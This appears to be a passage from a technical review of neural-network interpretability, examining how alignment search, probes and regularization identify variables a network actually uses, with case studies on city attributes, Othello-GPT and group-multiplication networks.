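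The separate scores for cities show what the extra training achieves. These are the results of alignment search on new cities:

| Target attribute | Cause, ordinary search | Iso, ordinary search | Cause, with extra training | Iso, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |

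The ordinary search is not penalized for changing other attributes, so it can copy the country along with the language and still get the new language right. Training it to keep the other attributes fixed greatly improves Iso but lowers Cause by about 17 to 22 points. For language, Cause fell further on new wordings, to 20%.

Iso can also be high when one attribute nearly always changes, because it is an average over the five other attributes. If four of them always stay fixed and the fifth stays fixed only 14% of the time, the average is still about 83%, the same as the score for country. Huang and colleagues found that country and language remained entangled even with the extra training, as did latitude and longitude, but they could separate language from continent.

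The same pairs were hard to separate for all five methods trained with labels or interventions. This suggests that the entanglement comes from the model rather than from any one method, although the methods also used the same cities and read the same token. The entanglement decreased with depth. For country, Iso rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16.

The two scores don't show why an attribute remains entangled. The copied component may contain both the country and the language, or it may contain only the country, and later layers may work out the language from it. In the second case, changing the country of Paris to Japan would make the model answer "Japanese" for the language even though the researchers had isolated the country perfectly. Iso counts this answer as a failure because the score requires the model to combine contradictory facts.

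### Later results for country, continent and language

Mueller and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with two newer models and three of the attributes. Half of the prompts were about the attribute the edit was meant to change and half were about another one, so an edit with no effect again scores about 50%. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, first for Gemma-2 2B and then for Llama-3.1 8B.

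| What the method copies | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by alignment search | 85%, 83% | 67%, 64% | 70%, 70% |
| Selected neurons | 71%, 80% | 65%, 59% | 58%, 64% |
| Selected principal components | 70%, 74% | 53%, 54% | 56%, 57% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 72%, 72% | 56%, 57% | 59%, 57% |
| The whole activation | 62%, 62% | 57%, 53% | 56%, 57% |

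Mueller and colleagues take these results as evidence that methods can separate the attributes, but the evidence is much stronger for continent than for country. A score of 85% requires the edit to change the continent on at least 70% of the prompts that test for this change, because the other half of the prompts can contribute at most 50 points. By the same reasoning, a score of 67% only requires the country to change on at least 34% of the prompts that test for it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than individual neurons, even though they are meant to separate variables.

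In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026), Li, Tan and colleagues studied which pairs of cities an alignment works for. They trained alignment search to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B and to keep other attributes fixed. On new examples, it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of only 14.3%. This is probably not comparable with the 70% in *MIB*, where half the prompts call for no change.

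Li, Tan and colleagues then drew a graph in which each input is a point and a line connects two inputs if copying works in both directions. The graph had only about 10% of the possible lines. A search for densely connected groups found one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, with an accuracy of about 98% within each. Swaps between languages mostly failed. They conclude that the component distinguishes a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

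Even that conclusion may be too strong. Copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer as "English", so a component with no effect would pass every such test. Suppose 30% of the cities speak English, 20% speak Spanish and the rest all speak different languages. Two cities chosen at random would then both speak English or both speak Spanish 0.3² + 0.2² = 13% of the time, and an edit with no effect would give the right answer for at least those pairs. An overall accuracy of 14.3% is therefore weak evidence that the component carries language at all. Showing that it does requires swaps between cities with different languages.

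The same study includes an artificial task in which one variable passes for another on most inputs. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 to compute

y = (a and b) or c,

where a, b and c are each true half the time. At one point in the network, alignment search seemed to find the output y, with an accuracy of about 78%. Dividing the inputs into groups revealed that this component was really c. When "a and b" is false, as it is for three quarters of the inputs, y and c are equal.

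The overall score is close to what this explanation predicts. If the network copies only c, its new answer is "(a and b) or c", with a and b from the base and c from the source. The algorithm copies y, so its answer uses a, b and c from the source. The two answers agree whenever "a and b" has the same value in both inputs, which is true for (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5% of pairs. In the other 37.5%, they agree only if the source's c is true, which is half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 62.5% + 18.75% ≈ 81%, even though the component never carries y.

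## Accurate probes whose directions the network does not use

In the task "(a and b) or c", the network used the component that alignment search found, but that component carried c rather than y. Researchers can also choose the right variable but find a direction for it that the network doesn't use.

Suppose an edit along an Othello probe's "mine" direction leaves the predicted moves unchanged. The network may not use ownership, or later layers may read ownership from one direction while the probe relies on another that also correlates with ownership. The edit alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same output.

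### Decoder weights and signal patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before neural network researchers did. They train decoders, which are probes for brain recordings, to predict things such as which hand a person imagines moving. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on a decoder's weights could cut the wrong tissue.

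Their simplest example has two measurement channels,

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). The second channel contains none of the signal but gets as large a weight as the first. The pattern that the signal produces is (1, 0), because a change in s affects only x₁.

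The weights show how to read a variable from the data, and the pattern shows how the data change with the variable. An edit that adds the pattern, (1, 0), to the data raises s by 1 and leaves d alone. An edit that adds the weights, (1, −1), raises s by 2 and also lowers d by 1, which may have side effects.

A linear classifier can even give the largest weight to a channel with no signal. In a second example, x₁ averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while x₂ averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best linear classifier uses x₂ to cancel some of the noise in x₁ and gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone.

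Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying a decoder's weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the data gives the pattern, up to scale:

a ∝ Σw.

For an ordinary least-squares decoder, the pattern is each channel's covariance with the target. For yes-or-no labels, it is the difference between the two classes' averages.

In simulations with 64 channels and a known pattern, the weights of an unregularized classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two kinds of regularization, which penalizes large weights, raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the weights with the formula raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularization does not make a decoder's weights interpretable.

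Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same difference in image classifiers. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions and measured how the activations changed. Classifier weights were better at separating images with and without a timestamp, but in every convolutional layer the pattern was closer to the measured change. The experiment shows how a timestamp changes the activations, but not whether the network uses that change.

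Switching from weights to patterns doesn't correct a wrongly named variable. If two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also includes channels that belong to the other. If Black is to move in every Othello position, color and ownership have exactly the same pattern.

### How a quiet direction gets a large weight

Researchers can test a probe of a neural network by editing the activity it reads, which brain researchers usually can't do with a decoder. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) applied this test to linear regression probes. They first worked out which directions such a probe favors.

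Start by subtracting the mean from the activations and the target, then describe the activations by their principal directions, the axes with uncorrelated coordinates that whitening also uses. For one of these directions, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j, fⱼ the target and w the probe's weight. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe's training objective splits into a separate problem for each direction, which is to minimize

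Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With a positive λ it is ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

wΣzⱼ² + λw = Σzⱼfⱼ,

and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

The covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

A direction unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it in a finite sample of n examples. If σ is the standard deviation along the direction and σ_f is that of the target, this accidental covariance is typically about σσ_f/√n. A probe fitted without a penalty divides the covariance by the variance σ², which gives the direction a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n). This weight grows without limit as σ shrinks.

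For example, take 10,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and a penalty of λ = 100, so that λ/n = 0.01:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| Unused, quiet | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Unused, very quiet | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

Without a penalty, the probe puts 99.9% of its squared weight on the two directions the network does not use. It still predicts well, because the very quiet coordinate typically changes the prediction by only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, compared with 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the used one. But if a researcher copies the coordinate along the probe's direction from one input to another, this transfers only about 0.06% of the difference along the used direction, compared with 99.8% with the penalty.

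When λ is very large, the variance hardly matters and the weights become proportional to the covariances, which make up Haufe and colleagues' pattern. Increasing the penalty therefore gradually turns a probe from a decoder into a signal pattern. This is why regularization brought the weights closer to the true pattern in their simulation, though not all the way.

### Beliefs and birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested their account on two networks. The first is a four-layer transformer that predicts the output of an artificial process and has a residual stream of 64 numbers. The process is always in one of three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An observer must track the probability of each state to predict the next symbol as well as possible. These three probabilities are the observer's belief, and a formula gives the correct belief after any sequence of symbols.

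The researchers fitted probes for the belief on every sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting each sequence by its probability. They then edited the activations so the probe's output moved to a chosen belief, and compared the network's predictions with those the chosen belief implies. They repeated this for 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points.

The second network is Llama-2-7B, with birth year as the variable. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already found directions that change the birth years that Llama 2 models output. Edits along one such direction changed the output for Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. A probe that fails on this task has therefore probably missed a usable direction.

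Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts that give a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token is the digit for the decade. They fitted probes to the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name. They then replaced the coordinate along the probe's direction with the coordinate from another person's prompt (an interchange intervention) and checked whether the model predicted the other person's decade. For comparison, they found a direction with distributed alignment search.

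The table gives mean squared errors. The error after edits is in squared decades for Llama, while the prediction error is computed on birth years scaled to a variance of 1.

| Network and direction | Prediction error | Error after edits | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, penalty 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
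| Small transformer, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, penalty 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularized probes predict best but are useless for edits. On Llama, their error is 13.7, the same as with no editing. The regularized probe and alignment search roughly halve that error, though even alignment search leaves a typical error of 2.5 decades.

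Alignment search trains on the error after edits, so its low error is expected. The regularized probe's similarly low error is more surprising, because Emneby and colleagues fitted each probe only to predict the variable and used the edits only to choose among about a dozen penalties.

The researchers measured the prediction errors on the same data they used to fit the probes, which hides severe overfitting on Llama. When they trained on 80% of the prompts, the unregularized probe's error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the regularized probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. By standard theory, with 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, an unregularized probe's error on new data should be about 1/(1 − 4,096/6,400)² ≈ 7.7 times its training error, close to the observed ratio of 0.38/0.05 = 7.6. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have exposed the bad probe on Llama.

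It would not have done so on the small transformer. The unregularized probe's held-out error there was 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the regularized probe, yet edits along the unregularized probe's direction still had almost no effect. Accidental covariance cannot explain the full fit on this network either, because the data include every possible sequence up to the maximum length. The unused directions must therefore have some real relation to the belief.

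One possible reason is that the probes read the activations just before the network's final step. That step only has to produce scores for three symbols, and only the differences between the scores matter, so it can use very few directions. The scores are also logarithms of probabilities, and a linear probe for the belief may need other directions to correct for the logarithm's curve. The regularized probe and alignment search, which use only directions that affect the output, both gave visibly distorted beliefs.

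In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the unregularized probe's squared weight. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic may account for a variance that small.

Several unused directions could affect the output in combination. To check, Emneby and colleagues limited alignment search to the principal directions with the largest weights in the unregularized probes. They found nothing that changed the output, either among 7 directions in the small transformer or among 100 in Llama. The check is much more thorough for the small transformer, because the 7 directions account for over 99.9% of the squared weight, while the 100 in Llama account for only 35%.

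On Llama, edits worked best with a penalty of 10,000, which adds 1.25 to each variance, and became less effective with larger penalties. The cause may be the principal direction with the most variance. Its variance is 25,570, so with 8,000 prompts its accidental covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8. A useful direction with a variance of 3.8 can't have a covariance above 1.95, even if it correlates perfectly with birth year. With a moderate penalty, dividing by the variance makes the high-variance direction's weight tiny, but with a very large penalty its weight could be close to the useful direction's.

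Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by testing edits. *RAPTOR* (2026) instead chooses it by accuracy on held-out data and still reports reliable control over the models' outputs. The derivation shows why an unregularized probe can go wrong, but it doesn't settle which method is better in general or guarantee that any penalty leads to a direction the network uses. It is for regression on quantities, whereas most probes classify.

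### Probes for truth and sentiment

For yes-or-no variables, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within classes and I is the identity matrix. Along each principal direction of Σ, this divides the difference in means by the variance plus λ, much like the ridge formula. A small λ gives a classifier that takes full account of the noise, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means.

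They tested these directions on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers and positive and negative reviews. To compare the edits fairly, they set each edit's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out data, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best λ was larger for edits than for probing. For truth, editing along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of editing along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and a direction in between did 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and for edits. Edits along these probes' directions do have an effect, so the complete failure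 on Llama-2-7B may be typical only of probes without any penalty.

Marks and Tegmark found that edits with two truth probes of similar accuracy had very different effects on a model. They edited statements' activations to make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete change). With both probes trained on statements about cities, edits to LLaMA-2-13B with logistic regression scored 0.13 for false statements and 0.19 for true ones, while edits with the difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. In the 70B model, the gap mostly disappeared, with scores of 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means.

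Taking the difference of means doesn't reliably find a direction the network uses either. Across 48 combinations of model and dataset, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that directions computed this way consistently had weak effects on the output, while those from two other kinds of truth probe worked more often.

### Features that only the probe uses

A network can also use only part of a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in a true-or-false task where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each feature.

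Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give less than one. Tiwari and colleagues call features near the top of both lists shared, and features near the top of only the probe's list probe-only. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
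|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| The features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| The features the output was most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Features selected by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features best aligned with the probe affected its reading three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. In a separate comparison, removing 16 shared features changed 13% of answers, while removing 16 probe-only features changed 6%. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

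The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output, so these features would be expected to affect the answers more. But sensitivity alone was a poor guide, at 5.4%. The fourth row shows that a probe can help find influential features if researchers also consider how active each feature is. A feature that matches the probe's direction but is rarely active contributes little to the probe's reading or the model's answer.

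Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the network uses part of what the probe reads. It is less clear that this part represents truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers changed and only 4% of the "False" ones. Removing a feature that favors the answer "True" regardless of the statement could have the same effect.

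Tiwari and colleagues avoided logistic regression probes for the main analysis because the weights were too unstable. Changing the regularization penalty left training accuracy between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the most weight could change almost completely. With the strongest penalty, the overlap between these features and the unregularized probe's top 30 was only 0.07, where 1 means identical sets.

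Probes that select only a few neurons have the same problem. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined neurons that seem to signal when a model is making up an answer. Of 22 neurons their probes selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the probes did not select. When they trained the probes with a different kind of penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked as highly again. Switching off nine of them lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions by 2.4 percentage points, so the selected neurons may be only some of the neurons that influence its answers.

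### After a failed edit

A failed edit along a probe's direction is evidence that the network doesn't use that direction, but the network may still use the variable. Before concluding that it doesn't, researchers can measure the variance along the direction, refit the probe with different penalties, try the difference of means, and run alignment search for the same variable. If all of these fail at several layers, it becomes much more likely that the network doesn't use the variable, at least not in a linear form.

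The editing method can also be at fault. When Tiwari and colleagues tried to take apart a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on tests, removing autoencoder features hardly changed the probe's reading. Those features accounted for only 26% of what the probe read, so removing them could not test the rest.

A fair comparison of two competing variables requires the same method for both. If edits succeed with a regularized probe for ownership and fail with an unregularized one for color, the difference in regularization may be the reason. In Othello-GPT, however, the evidence against color is mainly the low accuracy of linear color probes. A lack of regularization can't explain that, since an unregularized regression has the lowest training error of any linear fit. Separately, edits along the ownership vector changed the predicted moves as expected.

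Regularization can't separate aliased variables, because the weight formula gives them the same direction, up to sign, at every penalty. Even when two variables differ, an edit meant to change one can succeed using the direction from a probe for the other. Marks and Tegmark computed a difference of means between likely and unlikely text, without using any true or false statements. Edits to LLaMA-2-13B along this direction scored 0.70 for making false statements seem true and 0.54 for the reverse, far higher than edits using a logistic regression probe trained on true and false statements about cities. The edits were tested on translations from Spanish, where the likely statements are nearly always the true ones.

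## Evidence from the parts that write and read the variable

A successful edit along a probe's direction shows that something later in the network responds to it, but not which parts respond or what they do with the information. The network's weights can show both. Because the residual stream is a running total, its coordinate along a direction u is the sum of the contributions from the move's embedding e and from the outputs p₁, p₂ and so on of the individual attention heads and neurons:

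u·x = u·e + u·p₁ + u·p₂ + …

Each term is the amount that one part writes along u. Researchers find the parts that read u by comparing u with each neuron's input weights. They can then describe what each part does in terms of each candidate variable and see which description is simplest. For color and ownership, they mainly check whether a part follows the same rule on Black's turns as on White's.

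### One neuron, one rule or two

Neuron 1393 in layer 5 of Othello-GPT is one of the neurons that led Nanda to train separate probes for odd and even moves. Nanda gives each square a row letter and a column number that starts at 0, so C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal that begins at the edge of the board. The neuron responds when C0 is empty and the other two squares are as follows:

| Player to move | In terms of color | In terms of ownership |
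|---|---|---|
| Black | D1 white, E2 black | D1 theirs, E2 mine |
| White | D1 black, E2 white | D1 theirs, E2 mine |

A single rule works for every turn if it is stated in terms of ownership, whereas a rule stated in terms of color has to reverse each turn. The ownership rule describes a position where C0 is a legal move because a disc there would flank the one on D1.

The color version of the rule is longer, and a single neuron cannot compute it from the colors and the turn. A neuron is strongly active only when a single weighted sum of its inputs is high. When D1 and E2 hold discs of opposite colors, the rule depends on whether E2's color matches the player to move. This is an exclusive-or, like the color of a disc in the earlier algebra, so no weighted sum of colors and turn can compute it. The neuron must read something that already takes the turn into account, as ownership does.

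In the positions from 50 games that activated the neuron most, D1 was always "theirs" and E2 always "mine". The weights fit the rule less well. Only 64% of the neuron's input comes from the directions the probe covers, so the neuron also reads something else. Its output strongly raises the score of C0, as expected, but also slightly raises the score of D1, which is already occupied when the rule applies. Nanda picked this neuron as a striking example, so it may not be typical.

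### Heads that follow one player's moves

Nanda and colleagues found that two attention heads in the first layer attend only to moves by one player, "me", and three attend only to moves by the other, "you". Each of these heads therefore switches between Black's moves and White's at every step. Nanda and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network works with ownership.

These heads could also be attending to every second move, counting back from the latest one, which gives the same moves in a game without forfeits. Heads in the first layer can only do it this way, because they compare two moves using only their squares and their places in the list, neither of which shows whether a player forfeited a turn in between. The first step of the calculation must therefore use "mine by move number", although later layers could correct it.

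The first layer's heads also record which squares are full. Nanda and colleagues used only the weights to calculate the vector that a head adds for each move, then compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, so playing on a square pushes the activation away from "empty". A probe applied immediately after these heads distinguished empty squares from filled ones 98.9% of the time. This shows where the network computes "empty", but not how it encodes the discs.

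### Rules for many neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is "theirs". Each prediction used at most four questions, which could be about who owned a square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

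Singh and colleagues fitted no trees with color labels, so this result shows that ownership labels work well for describing neurons, but not that they work better than color labels. A tree for neuron 1393 that used color would first have to split on whose turn it is and then repeat the rule, with the colors reversed, for the other player. Fitting both kinds of tree to the same neurons would give a direct comparison.

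The parts of the network that write the board state give a stronger argument that it represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work on neuron 421 in layer 1, which responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A neuron writes along the same vector however active it is, so it can't write "black" after Black's moves and "white" after White's, as it would have to if it labeled newly flipped discs by color. It can write "theirs" every time, because that label is correct whoever made the move.

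Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neurons as their trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two lines along which a move there could be legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one line, then compared positions in which only that line made the move legal with positions in which only the other did. The move lost more than 90% of its probability in 28.7% of the first group of positions and 9.4% of the second. When they left out the 12 squares next to the center, where the results had been poor, the figures were 34.4% and 7.9%. The neurons therefore help mainly with the moves that their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to find those moves.

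### Is there a second copy of the board?

If a network stores the board twice, some of its parts may read a copy that the probe has missed. To look for a second copy, Singh and colleagues trained an ownership probe for each square on the activations after layer 5, which was 99.4% accurate. They then removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which they describe as no better than random, and they conclude that the board representation is unique.

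The result appears to rule out a second linear copy of ownership at that layer, but 33% is surprisingly low, since always answering "empty" would be right about 46% of the time. The figure makes sense if it is accuracy averaged equally over the three labels. If it is ordinary accuracy, the new probe did worse than always answering "empty", and its training may have gone wrong.

A single removal would also usually leave something behind. In Haufe and colleagues' example, where the channels are s + d and d, the best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the channels, s + 2d, which still correlates with s. In Othello, the number of moves so far helps predict whether a square is empty, so even a trace of that count in the remaining activations should have raised the new probe's score above chance.

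The experiment can't rule out a copy of the board that stores color, because a linear ownership probe couldn't read it. The evidence against a linear color copy comes from linear color probes, which fail on the full activations. The network could also still hold a nonlinear copy of the board. A nonlinear probe trained after the removal could reveal one, but it might also reconstruct the board from information about the moves, so its score would have to beat a baseline computed from the moves.

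### Legal moves before the board

Nanda and colleagues found a sign that Othello-GPT has a shortcut late in the game. They compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves, which they found by applying the network's final step to every layer. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on.

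Requiring all 64 squares to be right is strict, since a probe that is 99.5% accurate on each square, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only 0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 73% of the time. But the pattern was similar when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only those that make the legal moves playable. Forfeited turns could still explain some cases, because the odd-and-even labels would then make a correct board count as incomplete.

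Nanda and colleagues point out that most squares are full late in the game, so a move to an empty one is more likely to be legal. The shortcut might, for example, combine "empty" with whether the player's discs surround the square. The network still uses the board at this stage, but some of the parts that promote legal moves may not read the full color encoding or the full ownership encoding.

### Multiplying permutations

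In Othello, the simpler description was easy to recognize once someone thought of it. But researchers studying small networks trained on group multiplication disagreed about the right description even though they could inspect every weight.

A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them. Multiplying by one element, the identity, changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c always equals a(bc). A small example is the set of six ways to rearrange three items, where the product ab means doing b first and then a. If the items sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with corner 1 at (1, 0), corner 2 at (−0.5, 0.87) and corner 3 at (−0.5, −0.87), each rearrangement rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2-by-2 matrix can describe that motion.

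| Rearrangement | Trace of its matrix | Items left in place | Item 3 goes to | Height of that corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 3 | corner 3 | −0.87 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | corner 3 | −0.87 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | corner 1 | 0 |
| Rotate 1→2→3→1 | −1 | 0 | corner 1 | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | corner 2 | 0.87 |
| Rotate 1→3→2→1 | −1 | 0 | corner 2 | 0.87 |

The matrices form a representation of the group, so multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their product. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. The trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is highest for the identity.

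The first two rearrangements leave item 3 in place. They form a subgroup, since the product of any two of them also leaves it in place. The cosets of this subgroup are the three pairs of rows in which both rows send item 3 to the same corner.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on several groups, including S₅, the group of 120 rearrangements of five items. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first input element, a, to one that depends on the second, b. It sets negative sums to zero and contributes the result to the score of every possible answer.

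They concluded that the network turns a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This trace is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In their main S₅ network, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. They also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations. For the larger representation, removing the ρ(ab) component raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the components for a and b separately made no difference.

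Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation in which each matrix is +1 or −1. In nearly every neuron, however, the number for each input was almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup.

The triangle shows how such a neuron could work. The neuron adds two numbers. The first is the height of the corner that a moves to corner 1, and the second is minus the height of the corner to which b moves item 3. They cancel exactly when ab moves item 3 to corner 1, so the neuron can be active only when ab moves item 3 elsewhere. Several such neurons together can identify the product ab without multiplying any matrices.

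The output scores don't show which of these accounts is correct. In every row of the table, the trace equals the number of items left in place minus 1. The trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is therefore the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The same relation holds for the standard representation, the larger of the two in the main S₅ network. A network that counts shared cosets can produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, and a researcher could recover ρ(ab) from either network.

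Other evidence favored cosets. The matrix account doesn't predict that a neuron's numbers will be constant within a coset. The output weights of neurons with the same coset also had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type. Among other interventions, Stander and colleagues replaced each neuron's ReLU with an absolute value, which lowered the loss, as their account predicted.

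### An account that covers both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset account can't apply. The interventions still had effects in the same direction, including the lower loss with absolute values, so their success on S₅ is weak evidence for cosets.

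Wu and colleagues explain both earlier findings using a set of vectors they call a ρ-set, which the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. The corners of the triangle are an example. In the networks that fit this account, a neuron's number for an input g has the form a·ρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and a is a fixed vector. In the table, b is corner 3 and a points straight up, which gives the heights in the last column. Those heights are weighted sums of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect, and they are constant within cosets, as Stander and colleagues would expect.

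Neither property implies the other. The trace is a sum of matrix entries, but it is not constant within cosets, since the first two rows of the table belong to the same coset and have different traces. A number that is 1 when item 3 stays in place and 0 otherwise is constant within cosets, but it combines the triangle representation with a constant, which counts as a second representation. Wu and colleagues prove that numbers with both properties always come from a ρ-set in which some element besides the identity leaves b in place. For a single neuron's response to one input, their description is therefore equivalent to the two earlier findings combined. It also describes how the neurons work together, with one neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set.

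This explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two four-dimensional representations, but networks learn one of them much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the common one has 5 vectors, so a complete set of pairs takes 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rare one has 10 vectors and so takes 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. On 100 networks trained on S₅, the ρ-set program took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The coset program never guaranteed more than 0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions, so its failure is weaker evidence than the ρ-set program's success. The ρ-set program also failed for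 about half the networks. Many of these lacked some of the pairs or used different vectors a for different neurons, although their neurons still had both of the earlier properties.

More recent theory supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that square each neuron's sum instead of using ReLU. It proves that, in an idealized form of training on all pairs, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate) and ends up with numbers essentially of the form a·ρ(g)b. Cosets alone don't explain why a neuron uses only one representation. But the theorem doesn't require b to be a special vector like a corner of the triangle. An arbitrary point in the plane has six different images under the six rearrangements, so a neuron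 based on it need not be constant within any coset.

### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

How simple a description is depends on the terms used. A neuron that is silent when the product moves item 3 to corner 1 can be described briefly with cosets, but describing it with matrix entries takes much longer. The same neuron can also use only one representation, which is short to state with matrices but awkward with cosets, since S₅ has 156 subgroups and only seven irreducible representations.

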